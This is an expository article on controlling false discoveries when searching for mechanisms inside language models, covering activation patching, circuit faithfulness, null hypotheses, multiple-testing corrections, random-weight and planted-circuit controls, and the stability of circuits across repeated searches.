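# Controlling false discoveries in hierarchical searches for mechanisms inside AI models

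## How a mechanism is located inside a model, and how the search can go wrong

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that explains a neural network's behaviour by the computation inside it. The developers of a large language model design its training, but they do not decide what each part of the finished model does, and in most cases nobody knows. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) lists among the field's goals monitoring AI systems for signs of dangerous reasoning and predicting how they will behave in new situations. Both goals require finding the parts of a model responsible for a behaviour. Researchers usually search for them by changing one part, checking whether the behaviour changes, and going on to the next part, often thousands of times. With so many attempts, some parts will look important by chance. Statisticians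 call these mistakes false discoveries and have developed methods to limit how many a search produces.

A *site* is any part of a model that a researcher can test for a role in a behaviour. A *localization claim* is a statement that a named site, or group of sites, produces or contributes to a behaviour.

### The parts of a model

Much work in this field uses GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. It has 124 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. Like other transformers, it splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a list of 768 numbers for each token, called the *residual stream*. Twelve *layers* read from this stream in turn and add their results to it. Each layer has 12 *attention heads*, which carry information between token positions, and one MLP (multilayer perceptron), which works on each position separately and contains 3,072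 *neurons*. A neuron's activation is a single number. After the last layer, the model computes a *logit*, or score, for every token that could come next, and tokens with higher logits are more probable.

An *edge* connects the output of one component to the input of a later one. Since every component can read from everything before it, edges far outnumber heads. Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, counted 32,491 edges in GPT-2 small, treating each head's query, key and value inputs separately. Of these edges, 31,320 go to the heads, 1,014 to the MLPs and 157 to the final output.

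Neurons and heads are convenient units, but a single neuron or head often responds to several unrelated kinds of input, as Sharkey and colleagues describe. Researchers therefore also use a *sparse autoencoder* (SAE), a second network trained to express a model's activations as combinations of a few *features* from a large learned set, in the hope that each feature has one meaning. In *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026) used an SAE with 24,576 features for one layer of GPT-2 small, 32 times the width of the residual stream.

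The *granularity* of a search is the size of the sites it tests, which ranges from coarse (whole layers) to fine (single neurons, features or edges). A finer search can support a more precise claim, but it has many more candidates to test.

### Patching one site

The natural next word after "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" is "Mary". In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) called this task indirect object identification and used it to study GPT-2 small. Across 100,000 such sentences, the model's logit for the right name exceeded its logit for the wrong one by 3.56 on average, which corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1 in favor of the right name.

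To find out which heads are involved, a researcher can use *activation patching*, which means replacing a site's activation with its value on another input and measuring how the output changes.

1. Write a second sentence that differs in one respect: "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave a drink to". The right answer is now "John".
2. Run the model on the original sentence and save the output of every head.
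3. Run the model on the altered sentence, but overwrite the output of one head with its saved value.
4. Read off the logit for "Mary" minus the logit for "John", and compare it with the same difference in an unpatched run.
5. Repeat for the other heads, and for many pairs of sentences.

Suppose the logit difference is +3.5 on the original sentence and −3.5 on the altered one, and patching a certain head raises the latter to −0.5. Patching that head has restored 3 of the 7 logits that separate the two runs. To test an edge, the researcher lets the overwritten value reach only one later component, a variant that Wang and colleagues introduced as path patching.

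In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) call the procedure above denoising and its reverse, in which altered values are pasted into the original run, noising. They caution that denoising tests whether a site is sufficient to restore the behaviour, whereas noising tests whether it is necessary to maintain it. If either of two heads can do a job alone, noising one of them changes nothing. Wang and colleagues found something close to this in GPT-2 small, where backup heads take over when the usual ones are disabled. The choice of second sentence also matters, because patching traces only what differs between the two sentences. A head that responds to sentences about shopping would go unnoticed here.

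Wang and colleagues used many such experiments to assemble a *circuit*, a subset of a model's components and connections said to produce a given behaviour. Their circuit has 26 heads. Some detect that "John" occurs twice, others steer attention away from the repeated name, and others copy the remaining name to the output. Researchers check a circuit by running it on its own, which Wang and colleagues did by replacing everything outside it with average activations. A circuit's *faithfulness* is how closely it reproduces the full model's behaviour in this test.

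### A search in stages

Patching every edge over hundreds of prompts takes a lot of compute, so Heimersheim and Nanda recommend starting at low granularity and then moving to smaller sites. Kadir, Hossain and colleagues (2026) ran such a search in *Where Do LLMs Retrieve Network Information?* to find the attention heads that retrieve information from a prompt. They gave five language models short records that pair a website's domain name with its IP address, and asked the models to copy out one or the other.

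Kadir and colleagues first removed each head in turn, by setting its output to zero, and measured how much the probability of the right answer fell. Each model had between 128 and 1,152 candidate heads. The researchers then used activation patching to score the 50 heads with the largest drops for necessity and sufficiency. They discarded heads whose removal harmed control tasks, such as arithmetic, as much as retrieval, and kept up to 20 of the rest with the highest combined scores. A further filter removed heads that merely react to network vocabulary, which left between one and nine per model. They looked for neurons only inside these heads, again by removing one at a time. By "neuron" they mean a single number in a head's output. The head search used 200 prompts per condition, the neuron search used 120, and each model had a single run.

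Every stage keeps the highest-ranked candidates. A top-50 list includes 50 heads whether or not that many matter, which is 39% of the candidates in the two models with only 128. If no head in a model mattered, sampling noise alone would still produce a ranking, and the search would still select the heads at the top.

Kadir and colleagues also checked their result in other ways. Detectors built on the selected heads recognised retrieval in new prompts with at least 99.5% accuracy and held up well on an independent set of internet records. Detectors built on neurons did worse. In one model, the detector based on the best neuron separated the two kinds of prompt perfectly on the original data, with an AUC of 1.000 (the probability that a positive example scores above a negative one, where 0.5 is guessing), but its AUC fell to 0.285 on the independent records. In three of the five models, the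 AUC on those records was below 0.5. A second search method, which removed heads in growing groups, agreed with the first on only 3 to 5 of 20 heads. This small agreement doesn't necessarily mean that either list is wrong, because removing either set of heads did about equal damage and many heads may do overlapping work. Neither the detectors nor the agreement between the lists gives an error rate for the search, because calculating one requires a definition of an error.

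### Where chance comes in

A trained network is deterministic, so patching the same head on the same two sentences gives the same logit difference every time, apart from rounding. Probability must therefore describe something other than variation between repeated runs.

The sampling error in a search for a mechanism comes mostly from the choice of prompts. Wang and colleagues generated their sentences from 15 templates with random names, places and objects, and a claim about an attention head concerns its average effect over every sentence those templates can produce. Researchers estimate that average from a sample, so the estimate varies from one sample to another. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a position paper named after a brain-imaging study that found apparent activity in a dead fish, points out that researchers also sample interventions, since an explanation has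 to predict the results of many possible interventions and they try only some of them.

A random seed, the number that starts a program's random number generator, often only selects the prompts, as Mahale says it does in his experiments. In other work, a seed may set the starting weights of an SAE or of the network itself, and variation between seeds then reflects the training of that SAE or network. Moghadasi and Ghaderi used seeds to select prompts. They compared SAE features on 300 indirect-object prompts to find those that are more active when GPT-2 small gets the answer wrong, then redrew the prompts with other seeds. The feature that had ranked first did so in only one of five draws. The ten strongest features had differed between failures and successes by similar amounts, from 2.66 to 2.93 standard deviations, so a modest change of prompts could easily reorder them.

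The analyst's choices are harder to handle because they aren't made at random. They include the metric, the altered sentence, the removal method and the threshold for keeping a site. Even the success rate of GPT-2 small on this task depends on them. Wang and colleagues counted a success whenever the model preferred the right name to the wrong one, and got 99.3%. Moghadasi and Ghaderi, with somewhat different prompts, required the right name to be the first word the model produced, and got 79.7%. When Mahale ran circuit searches under thousands of combinations of published settings, one of the two most common conclusions placed the behaviour in early layers and the other placed it in late layers. A p-value from one analysis doesn't reflect this variation, or the fact that a researcher who tries three metrics and reports the best has in effect run three searches.

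### Three things a finding can be tested against

A statistical test starts from a *null hypothesis*, the default explanation that the researcher hopes to rule out. The *p-value* is the probability of getting a result at least as extreme as the one observed if the null hypothesis were true. If the p-value is at or below a level fixed in advance, commonly 0.05, the researcher rejects the null hypothesis and counts the result as a discovery. When the null hypothesis is true, a valid test at the 0.05 level wrongly rejects it at most 5% of the time.

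For a single site, the natural choice is the *effect null*, the hypothesis that the site's average effect over the stated population of prompts is no larger than a stated threshold. A threshold of zero makes a poor null. Cohen (1990), a psychologist, argued that a difference of exactly zero hardly ever occurs in the real world, so a test with a large enough sample will always reject it. This argument is especially strong for neural networks, because each head adds something to a stream that all later components read, and nothing in training forces its contribution to cancel out exactly.

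Suppose a head has an average effect of 0.01 logits, which is negligible beside 3.56, and a standard deviation of 0.5 across prompts. With 200 prompts, the average is 0.3 standard errors from zero, which is far from significant. With 10,000 prompts it is 2 standard errors away, which is significant at 0.05, and with 100,000 it is more than 6 away. Prompts of this sort are easy to generate, so the number of "discoveries" would depend largely on how many the researcher used. A few sites have an effect of exactly zero, such as an SAE feature that never fires on the prompts in question, but with enough prompts the null hypothesis of zero effect would be rejected for almost all the others. If effects are instead tested against a threshold of, say, 0.1 logits, more data brings the answer closer to the truth, but the researcher has to justify the threshold.

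A whole circuit needs a different comparison, with randomly drawn circuits of a stated size. The *random-circuit null* is the hypothesis that the circuit does no better than these. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, define it precisely as the hypothesis that the candidate's probability of being more faithful than a random circuit is below a chosen figure, such as 90%. To test this, one draws random circuits and counts how many the candidate beats. If it beats 29 out of 29, the p-value is 0.9 to the power of 29, or 0.047. The size must be stated because a larger random circuit contains more of the model and tends to imitate it better. A circuit can beat every random circuit of its size even if half of its heads do nothing, because the test doesn't examine individual members.

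The *random-network null* is the hypothesis that the finding would be as strong in the same architecture with random weights. It guards against methods that return plausible findings on networks that have learned nothing, as several popular ones do. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* sets out the test. Run the complete analysis on the trained model and on B randomised copies, and count the copies whose score equals or exceeds that of the trained model. The p-value is

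p = (1 + number of such copies) / (B + 1).

With 100 copies, the smallest possible p-value is therefore about 0.0099. That is low enough for one finding but becomes a serious limit when there are many.

### What happens at level 0.05

Suppose no site in GPT-2 small matters for some behaviour, and a researcher tests each site against the effect null at level 0.05. If each test has exactly a 5% chance of a false positive, the expected number of false positives is 0.05 times the number of tests.

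| Sites | Number tested | Expected false positives |
|---|---|---|
| Layers | 12 | 0.6 |
| Attention heads | 144 | 7.2 |
| MLP neurons | 36,864 | about 1,843 |
| Edges | 32,491 | about 1,625 |

So a researcher could report seven heads, or well over a thousand neurons, in a model that contains nothing to find. Testing the layers first does not by itself protect against false discoveries among their neurons, since one real neuron is enough for its whole layer to pass the test.

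These expectations hold under any dependence between the tests, because the average of a sum is the sum of the averages whether or not the terms are related. The tests here are dependent because they all use the same prompts and the sites feed into each other. Dependence changes how the errors are spread over repeated searches. In the extreme case where all 32,491 edge tests always gave the same result, 95% of searches would report no edges and 5% would report all of them, but the average would still be about 1,625 per search.

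### Error rates for many tests

Most fields now use the vocabulary of *Controlling the False Discovery Rate* (Benjamini and Hochberg, 1995). Let R be the number of discoveries in a search and V the number of those that are false. The *family-wise error rate* (FWER) is the probability of at least one false discovery (V ≥ 1). The *false discovery proportion* (FDP) is V/R, the share of a search's discoveries that are false, or zero if there are no discoveries. The *false discovery rate* (FDR) is the expected value of the FDP over repetitions of the search.

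The Bonferroni rule tests each of m sites at level α/m, which keeps the FWER at or below α however the tests depend on one another. With α at 0.05, the threshold is 0.00035 for the 144 heads and about 0.0000015 for the edges. The notebook *Multiple Testing, Multiple Comparisons* (2024) points out that even fully independent tests would permit only a slightly looser threshold, and that a much looser one is possible only when the tests are positively associated. The rule is hard to use with the random-network test, because a researcher who tests the 144 heads separately would need 2,879 randomised copies of the model to reach 0.00035.

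The Benjamini-Hochberg rule limits the FDR to a level q. To apply it, a researcher sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest and compares the i-th with i × q/m. The researcher then finds the last p-value at or below its limit and rejects the null for that site and all those before it. The example below uses five invented heads, with α and q both set to 0.05.

| Head | p-value | Bonferroni limit | Benjamini-Hochberg limit |
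|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.004 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| B | 0.023 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| C | 0.028 | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| D | 0.045 | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| E | 0.600 | 0.01 | 0.05 |

Without any correction, four heads count as discoveries. Bonferroni leaves only A. Benjamini-Hochberg leaves A, B and C. It ranks the heads from smallest p-value to largest and accepts every head up to the last one that meets its limit. That head is C, so B counts even though it misses its own limit.

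If B in fact does nothing, the FDP of this search is one third, even though the procedure held the FDR at 5%. This can happen because the FDR is the average FDP over hypothetical repeats of the search. Benjamini and Hochberg showed that the FDP cannot be controlled in each single search, because when every null is true, one discovery is enough to make it 100%. In that situation the FDR equals the FWER. Otherwise the FDR is the same or lower, so controlling it instead of the FWER allows more discoveries. Benjamini and Hochberg recommended controlling the FDR for screening, where a few false leads do little harm to the next round of work, and saw a case for controlling the FWER where a single error would undermine the whole conclusion.

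The 1995 guarantee assumed independent tests. Benjamini and Yekutieli (2001), in *The Control of the False Discovery Rate in Multiple Testing Under Dependency*, extended it to a form of positive dependence, in which a high value of one test statistic makes high values of the others more likely. Sites in a network may not meet this condition. In this task, for example, GPT-2 small has heads that push towards the wrong name. Benjamini and Yekutieli also proved that the rule works under arbitrary dependence if one divides q by 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/m. With five heads the divisor is 2.28, and only A still passes. With 32,491 edges it is about 11.

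Correcting for the number of tests does not help when the tests address the wrong hypothesis. Moghadasi and Ghaderi tested whether each of 24,576 features differed in activity between prompts that GPT-2 small failed and prompts it got right. At an uncorrected threshold of 0.05 they could have expected up to 1,229 false positives, so they used Holm's method, a refinement of Bonferroni that also limits the FWER, and 146 features passed. The strongest, labelled "cryptographic keys", was active almost only when the object in the sentence was "the keys", and the model got 42 of those 45 sentences wrong. The difference in activity was therefore very large in their sample, but when they removed the feature, accuracy on those sentences went from 6.7% to 4.4%, so the model did no better without it. Whether the feature affected the answer was a separate hypothesis, and they needed the ablation to test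 it.

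## Searches where the right answer is known in advance

Nobody can count the false discoveries in a search on GPT-2 small, because there is no complete list of the parts that matter for each behaviour. Researchers therefore test their methods on networks whose contents they control. A network with random weights has learned nothing, so any learned mechanism that a method finds there is a false positive. Researchers can also plant a mechanism of their own design in a network and check how much of it the method recovers.

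### Probing a network with random weights

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes a small experiment on BERT, a language model Google released in 2018. The researchers gave BERT random weights, ran 300 sentences from film reviews through it, and averaged each layer's activations over the tokens in each sentence. They then looked for signs of sentiment, meaning whether the reviewer liked the film. They computed the principal components of the activations, which are the directions along which they vary most, and correlated each with the sentiment labels. Several correlations had p-values below 0.05. They also trained a *probe*, a simple classifier that predicts a label from activations, and it did better than guessing on sentences it hadn't been trained on.

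Some of the correlations would appear by chance, because the experiment tests many components in several layers. Correcting for the number of tests would remove most of these. It wouldn't remove the probe's success, which carries over to new sentences and so probably reflects something real in the activations. The mistake with the probe is comparing it only with guessing.

As a remedy, the paper proposes comparing the trained network with randomised copies, a test of the random-network null. The researchers tried this on three probing tasks, with 20 copies for each. For sentiment and parts of speech, they used BERT and randomised all its weights. For geography, they used Pythia-160m, from a family of open language models of different sizes, but kept its trained *embeddings*, the vectors that represent each token at the input.

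| Information probed for | Compared with simple guessing | Compared with 20 randomised copies |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of a film review (1,000 sentences) | Every layer does better, by a wide margin | No layer does significantly better |
| Part of speech of each word (500 sentences) | Layers outside the middle also do better | Only the middle layers do significantly better |
| Latitude and longitude of a named place | The embeddings alone do better, by about 100 standard deviations | The final layers do better, by about 25 standard deviations |

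The test therefore removed every finding about sentiment and some about parts of speech. Even in the middle layers, the advantage over randomised copies was much smaller than the advantage over guessing.

The sentiment result may understate what BERT has learned. People have long used BERT to classify reviews, and in this experiment the trained network's advantage over the random copies grew in the later layers. With 20 copies, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or 0.048, so a trained layer passes the 0.05 threshold only if it beats every copy. If one copy does equally well, the p-value rises to 0.095. With a Bonferroni correction for BERT's 12 layers, no layer could pass with fewer than 239 copies. Failing to reject the null with 20 copies is therefore weak evidence that a layer has learned nothing about sentiment.

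### Interpretable features without training

Unlike a probe, an SAE (sparse autoencoder) does not look for something the researcher chose in advance. For *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on randomised versions of the same models. Some versions had the weights from before training began. In others, the researchers replaced each weight matrix with random numbers of the same mean and variance, and either kept or replaced the trained embeddings.

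Heap and colleagues judged the SAEs with a common automatic score. A language model reads passages in which a feature is active and writes a description of the feature. It then sees passages with certain tokens marked and has to tell, from the description alone, whether the marks show where the feature was active. The score is an AUC, so guessing would give 0.5. They scored 100 features from each SAE. In the smallest model, the randomised networks scored lower than the trained one, but the gap narrowed as the models grew, and in the largest the results overlapped.

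For example, one such SAE found a feature in layer 20 of a 6.9-billion-parameter model with entirely random weights. The three passages that activate it most strongly are about an orchestra in Starkville, a company called Stark Raving Solutions and the comic-book hero Tony Stark. The automatic description was "Nouns representing individuals or entities possessing or having authority over something". The feature just responds to the token "Stark", and even an untrained network keeps different tokens distinct.

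Heap and colleagues did separate the networks with a different measurement, how widely each feature's activity was spread over different tokens. In trained models the spread increased from layer to layer, as one would expect if later layers respond to more abstract properties of the text. In randomised models it stayed low, so most features responded to only one or a few tokens. Only the trained models had features that were both widely spread and easy to describe. The SAEs may well have found learned features in the trained models, even though the average score couldn't show it.

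Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained model and randomised parts of the SAE instead. They worked mainly with Gemma-2-2B, an open model from Google, and SAEs with 73,728 features. An SAE has an encoder, which determines when each feature is active, and a decoder, which gives each feature a direction in the space of activations. In one version, they fixed the decoder at random values and trained the rest. In another, they fixed the encoder's weights and trained only its thresholds and the decoder. If the usual scores measured whether an SAE had found the model's own features, these versions should have scored far worse than ordinary SAEs.

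| Test | Partly random SAEs | Fully trained SAEs |
|---|---|---|
| Share of variance in the activations that the SAE reproduces | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Automatic interpretability score | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Predicting a concept from a few features | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Changing one fact by editing features | 0.73 | 0.72 |

In a third version, the SAE's decoder directions could move during training as long as their cosine similarity with their random starting points stayed at 0.8 or more. (Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones.) This SAE could still learn a good deal, because Gemma's activations have 2,304 dimensions, and in so large a space a direction can stay within this limit and have a similarity of about 0.6 with almost any target. Two random directions would typically have a similarity of about 0.02. The SAE's high scores are therefore less surprising than those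 of an SAE with a completely fixed decoder.

### Matching an algorithm to a random network

Interventions test what a network does with its activations, but this may not solve the problem. *Causal abstraction* is one such method. The researcher proposes an algorithm that could produce the behaviour and looks for its variables inside the network. For indirect object identification, the algorithm might have one intermediate variable that records whether the first or the second name is repeated. The researcher then trains a mapping between activations and this variable. To test the mapping, they take the part of the activation that supposedly holds the variable, copy it from one prompt to another, and check whether the network's answer changes as the algorithm predicts. The share of correct predictions is the *interchange intervention accuracy*.

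Most researchers allow only linear mappings, which amount to rotating the space of activations. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that without this limit, any algorithm for a task can be matched perfectly to any network that solves it, under a few conditions. The main ones are that different inputs never lead to the same activations and that each layer can be set to produce any possible output.

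Sutter and colleagues also tested networks that can't do the task. A non-linear mapping reached 100% accuracy on indirect object identification in Pythia models with random weights. In a second task, where a network has to determine whether two pairs of vectors are both equal or both unequal, accuracy was more than 80% in small random networks. They also followed a 410-million-parameter Pythia model through its training. The model began to learn indirect object identification only at about step 3,000, but an eight-layer mapping had nearly perfect accuracy at every step they tested, including before training.

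Linear mappings gave more sensible results. Their accuracy rose with the model's own performance and was nearly perfect only in the fully trained model. But a linear mapping sometimes scored higher than the model on the task, so part of that accuracy may have come from the mapping itself.

The choice of test data also mattered. The non-linear mapping did badly when the test sentences contained names that weren't in the training sentences, apparently because it had memorised how the network represents particular names. An ordinary test set, with new sentences but the same names, did not reveal this.

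### What random weights preserve

A defender of these methods could reply that their findings in random networks aren't false, because a random network's activations can still carry a lot of information about the text. If the word "terrible" affects the activations, a probe can use that effect to predict a bad review. The probe's result would then be correct about the activations, and the only error would be to say that the network had learned about sentiment.

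The evidence mostly supports this reply. Sutter and colleagues proved that, ignoring rounding error, a transformer with random weights keeps different inputs distinct in every layer with probability 1. This doesn't guarantee that a simple probe can read the information, but other results suggest that it often can. In a small experiment by Heap and colleagues, passing word vectors through a random two-layer network made them easier to express with a few SAE features. In a control in their main study, they kept the trained weights but gave every occurrence of a token a new random embedding, and the interpretability scores fell to near chance. The scores thus depended more on consistent information about the tokens than on training.

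Whether a finding is false depends on what the researcher claims. "Sentiment can be predicted from layer 6" may be true of a random network, and may be all that someone building a detector needs. The localization claim "Layer 6 produces the model's sentiment classification" is false of a random network, because it does not classify sentiment. A trained network can also contain information it does not use. In GPT-2 small, the "cryptographic keys" feature predicted errors but did not cause them. The fact that random weights preserve information is a weaker defence of causal abstraction, which makes claims about mechanisms. A flexible mapping can use that information to solve the task even when the network does not.

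Random networks are also a weak comparison. Training changes almost everything about a network, including how it represents common words and grammar, so a site can outscore every randomised copy without contributing to the behaviour in question. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* itself calls the correction of such artifacts "a very low bar". A trained network that lacks the behaviour is a stronger comparison. Sutter and colleagues report results for two such networks, the Pythia models with 31 million and 70 million parameters, which never learn indirect object identification. The non-linear mapping could match the algorithm to these models too, though less accurately than to random ones.

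Finally, a random network can't reveal what a method misses. A method that never reports anything would get a perfect record on it.

### Planting something to find

When researchers know what a network contains, they can measure *recall*, the share of the true sites that a search finds, as well as the false discovery proportion (FDP). Korznikov and colleagues ran a similar test on SAEs using artificial data. They drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space as the true features and made each data point by adding up about 20 of them. They trained four types of SAE, each set to the true number of features and the true average number active at once.

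When all the true features were equally common, a type of SAE called TopK recovered 99.9% of them. The other three types recovered almost none, although they reproduced about 67% of the variance in the data. BatchTopK, for example, closely matched (with a cosine similarity above 0.8) only 3 of the 3,200 true features. In a more realistic version, where some features were thousands of times more common than others, all four types reproduced about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features and the others 7% to 9%. Nearly all the recovered features were among the most common, so an SAE of this kind would be a poor tool for finding rarely active features. Each SAE had 3,200 features of its own, so most of those in the three weaker types must have been duplicates or have matched no true feature.

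To test a circuit search, researchers need a whole network whose computation is known. Tracr (Lindner et al., 2023) compiles a human-written program into the weights of a transformer, so the program determines what every part does. The resulting network has little of the redundancy and overlap that make trained models hard to study. InterpBench (Gupta et al., 2024) offers a compromise with "semi-synthetic" networks, which are trained to carry out a specified circuit.

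Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) created *MIB*, a benchmark for comparing interpretability methods. Following InterpBench, they trained a model to contain a known circuit for indirect object identification. Each method scores every edge for importance, and the researchers calculated the AUC, here the probability that an edge in the true circuit scores higher than one outside it. They also tested the methods on ordinary models, where they could measure only faithfulness. The last column below gives the average gap between the circuit and the full GPT-2 small as the circuit grows from nothing to the whole model, so 0 is best.

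| Method | How it scores an edge | AUC, planted circuit | Faithfulness gap, GPT-2 small |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAP-IG (activations) | Estimates the effect of patching from gradients, in several steps | 0.81 | 0.03 |
| Uniform gradient sampling | Learns which edges the model can do without | 0.74 | 0.03 |
| EAP | Estimates the effect of patching from gradients, in one step | 0.73 | 0.03 |
| Information flow routes | Compares the vectors at its two ends, without intervening | 0.71 | 0.28 |
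| Random scores | Draws a number at random | 0.44 | 0.75 |
| Exact edge patching | Patches each edge and measures the effect | 0.28 | 0.02 |

Random scores should have an AUC of about 0.5, so the 0.44 here gives an idea of how much chance affects the results. The difference between 0.71 and 0.74 probably means little. Exact patching's score of 0.28 is odd, because the gradient methods are meant to approximate it with less compute. Mueller and colleagues point out that they ran exact patching on fewer examples because it is slow, and that testing edges one at a time may not predict what happens when many change together. Neither explanation seems sufficient for such a low score. Having fewer examples should mostly add noise, which would pull the AUC towards 0.5, and the gradient methods also treat edges separately. Exact patching had the smallest faithfulness gap on GPT-2 small. That is a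 different model, so the two results don't contradict each other, but they show that success on one measure doesn't guarantee success on the other.

A method can have a respectable AUC and a very high FDP, because AUC is not an error rate. Suppose a model has 1,000 edges, of which 50 belong to the true circuit, and the scores in each group follow bell curves of equal width. With an AUC of 0.81, a cut-off that includes 40 of the 50 true edges would also include about 327 of the 950 others, so 89% of the reported edges would be false. A stricter cut-off that includes only 25 true edges would still include about 102 others, for an FDP of 80%. Real scores may not follow bell curves, but when true edges are rare, even a modest error rate among the other edges produces more false discoveries than true ones.

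### When the worse circuit gets the higher score

Most searches on real models have no planted circuit to check against, so researchers choose between candidates by their faithfulness. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether this method selects the better candidate. They used ten InterpBench models and four tasks in ordinary pretrained models, including indirect object identification, for which earlier studies had described circuits.

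The researchers calculated two numbers for each candidate circuit. Faithfulness measured how closely the circuit's probabilities for the possible answers matched the full model's on 100 prompts. They tried three replacements for the signals from outside the circuit: activations from another prompt (*resampling*), average activations, and zeros. Agreement measured how often the circuit gave the same answer as the full model on 100 other prompts, except in one task, where they counted correct answers instead. They always used resampling to measure agreement. A *misranking* occurs when, of two circuits of equal size, the one with lower agreement has higher faithfulness.

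The researchers ran one search method, EAP-IG, 30 times with different prompts on each of the four pretrained-model tasks, which produced 92 distinct circuits in total. They then compared every two circuits for the same task, 1,254 pairs in all. Faithfulness misranked 24.4% of these pairs with resampling and 46.2% with average activations, which is close to the 50% expected by chance. Three other search methods had misranking rates between 13.2% and 20.6% with resampling.

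These percentages overstate the problem because most of the circuits were nearly equally good. In the misranked pairs, the worse circuit's agreement was lower by an average of 1.10 percentage points with resampling and 1.54 with average activations. Geng and colleagues ran each of the 100 test prompts with three different sources of replacement activations, so a gap of this size is three to five runs out of 300. A new sample of prompts could easily reverse the order of many of these pairs. The two numbers also measure different things, since a small change in probabilities can flip an answer when two options are close, while a larger change may leave the answer the same.

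Stronger evidence comes from a second experiment, which used no search method. The researchers took the known circuits and swapped anywhere from one component to 75% of the circuit for components outside it. In a task where the model has to complete a range of years with a later year, zero replacement misranked 53.4% of pairs of altered circuits, with an average gap of 25.5 points. In one InterpBench model, faithfulness with zero replacement misranked 71.7% of the comparisons between the planted circuit and an altered one, with an average gap of 61.3 points. Sampling noise can't explain gaps that large. With resampling, the misranking rate for that model was only 1.1%, so most of the errors there came from the choice of replacement. Resampling still caused some serious errors elsewhere. In the four pretrained-model tasks, 333 of its 2,879 misrankings between altered circuits involved a gap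 of at least five points.

Geng and colleagues attribute the misrankings to the replacements. The components inside a circuit normally receive signals from the rest of the model, and replacing those signals may make them behave in ways they never would in the full model. A circuit can then score well because it happens to tolerate the replacements. To test this, they took 100 misrankings that had persisted on new prompts and restored some of the original signals from outside the circuits. This put the better circuit first in 96 cases, both on the prompts used to choose which signals to restore and on new ones. In 60 cases, restoring about 5% of the groups of outside connections was enough.

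This supports their explanation, but their test for repair was lenient. They tried up to 50 random sets of connections for each pair and counted the pair as repaired if any set worked on both groups of prompts. A useful control would be to make the same number of attempts on pairs that faithfulness had ranked correctly and see how many of those rankings could be reversed.

Misranking was much rarer in InterpBench, whose models have planted circuits, than in pretrained models. For EAP-IG, the InterpBench rates were 2.5% with resampling and 2.4% with average activations, respectively about a tenth and a twentieth of the rates in pretrained models. Across all four search methods, the rates with resampling were 8.7% in InterpBench and 18.0% in pretrained models. The tasks and models differ in other ways too, but lower rates would be expected if planted circuits are cleaner than learned ones.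 A method's error rate on this kind of benchmark therefore probably understates its error rate in a real model.

Even a planted circuit may not be a definite right answer. In one InterpBench model, the planted circuit matched the full model's output on 97.8% of test prompts, while the circuits that EAP-IG found matched it on 100%. The EAP-IG circuits were the same size as the planted one, but the difference in scores shows that they weren't identical to it. Part of the reason may be that InterpBench's evaluation keeps or replaces whole components, not single edges. To reproduce its results, Geng and colleagues had to include every outgoing edge of the components in the circuit, and some of these edges may do nothing. For the pretrained models, the reference circuit is only an earlier finding. On one of the four tasks, completing the documentation of a Python function, the published circuit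 gave the model's answer just 34% of the time, and three of the four search methods found circuits that did slightly better on average.

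## The same search repeated with other reasonable choices

An ordinary language model has no planted circuit to check an answer against, but a researcher can repeat the search and see whether the answer changes. The repeat might use fresh prompts, or a different but equally reasonable metric, threshold or intervention.

Studies of this kind usually compare circuits by their *overlap* (the Jaccard index), which is the number of edges two circuits share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them. Two 20-edge circuits with 10 edges in common have an overlap of 10/30, or 33%. Overlap also depends on the circuits' relative sizes, so a 10-edge circuit that lies entirely inside a 1,000-edge circuit has an overlap of only 1% with it.

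### New prompts and new settings

*Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2026) treats the search for a circuit as an estimation problem. The researcher estimates each edge's average effect from a sample of prompts, then uses a selection rule to turn the estimates into a circuit. Slight noise in the estimates can push an edge across the rule's cut-off and so produce a visibly different circuit.

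They first measured the noise in GPT-2 small. When they patched edges exactly, the standard deviation of an edge's effect across prompts was often about half its mean. With EAP, a faster method that estimates effects from gradients, it often exceeded the mean. If the standard deviation equals the mean, averaging over 100 prompts gives a standard error of a tenth of the mean. An error that size hardly matters for an edge far above the cut-off, but it can easily change the order of edges with similar scores.

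They then ran EAP-IG repeatedly on three tasks: indirect object identification, choosing a verb that agrees with its subject, and completing a range of years. They used GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B, an open model from Meta. Some repeats used a *bootstrap*, a new dataset drawn from the original prompts with replacement, so some prompts appear several times and others not at all.

| Source of the new prompts | Average overlap between circuits | Prompts where circuit and model disagree |
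|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap of the original prompts | 56% | 44% |
| New datasets of the same kind | 79% | 30% |
| Paraphrases | 80% | 15% |

The paraphrase experiment left out the verb task, on which the Llama circuits disagree with the model about three quarters of the time. Without that task, the 30% in the second row falls to about 16%, so paraphrasing has almost no advantage. The bootstrap result is harder to explain, because a bootstrap should imitate the variation between fresh samples and produce an overlap close to the one in the second row. On the indirect-object task, the bootstrapped Llama circuits disagreed with the model on 66% to 69% of prompts, compared with 15% to 22% for circuits from new datasets, so something other than sampling probably differed between the two experiments.

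Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest that researchers call a circuit stable only if its average overlap under a bootstrap is above 80%. Of the eight combinations of model and task they report, only GPT-2 small on the verb task passes, with an overlap of 100% for a circuit that appears to consist of a single edge.

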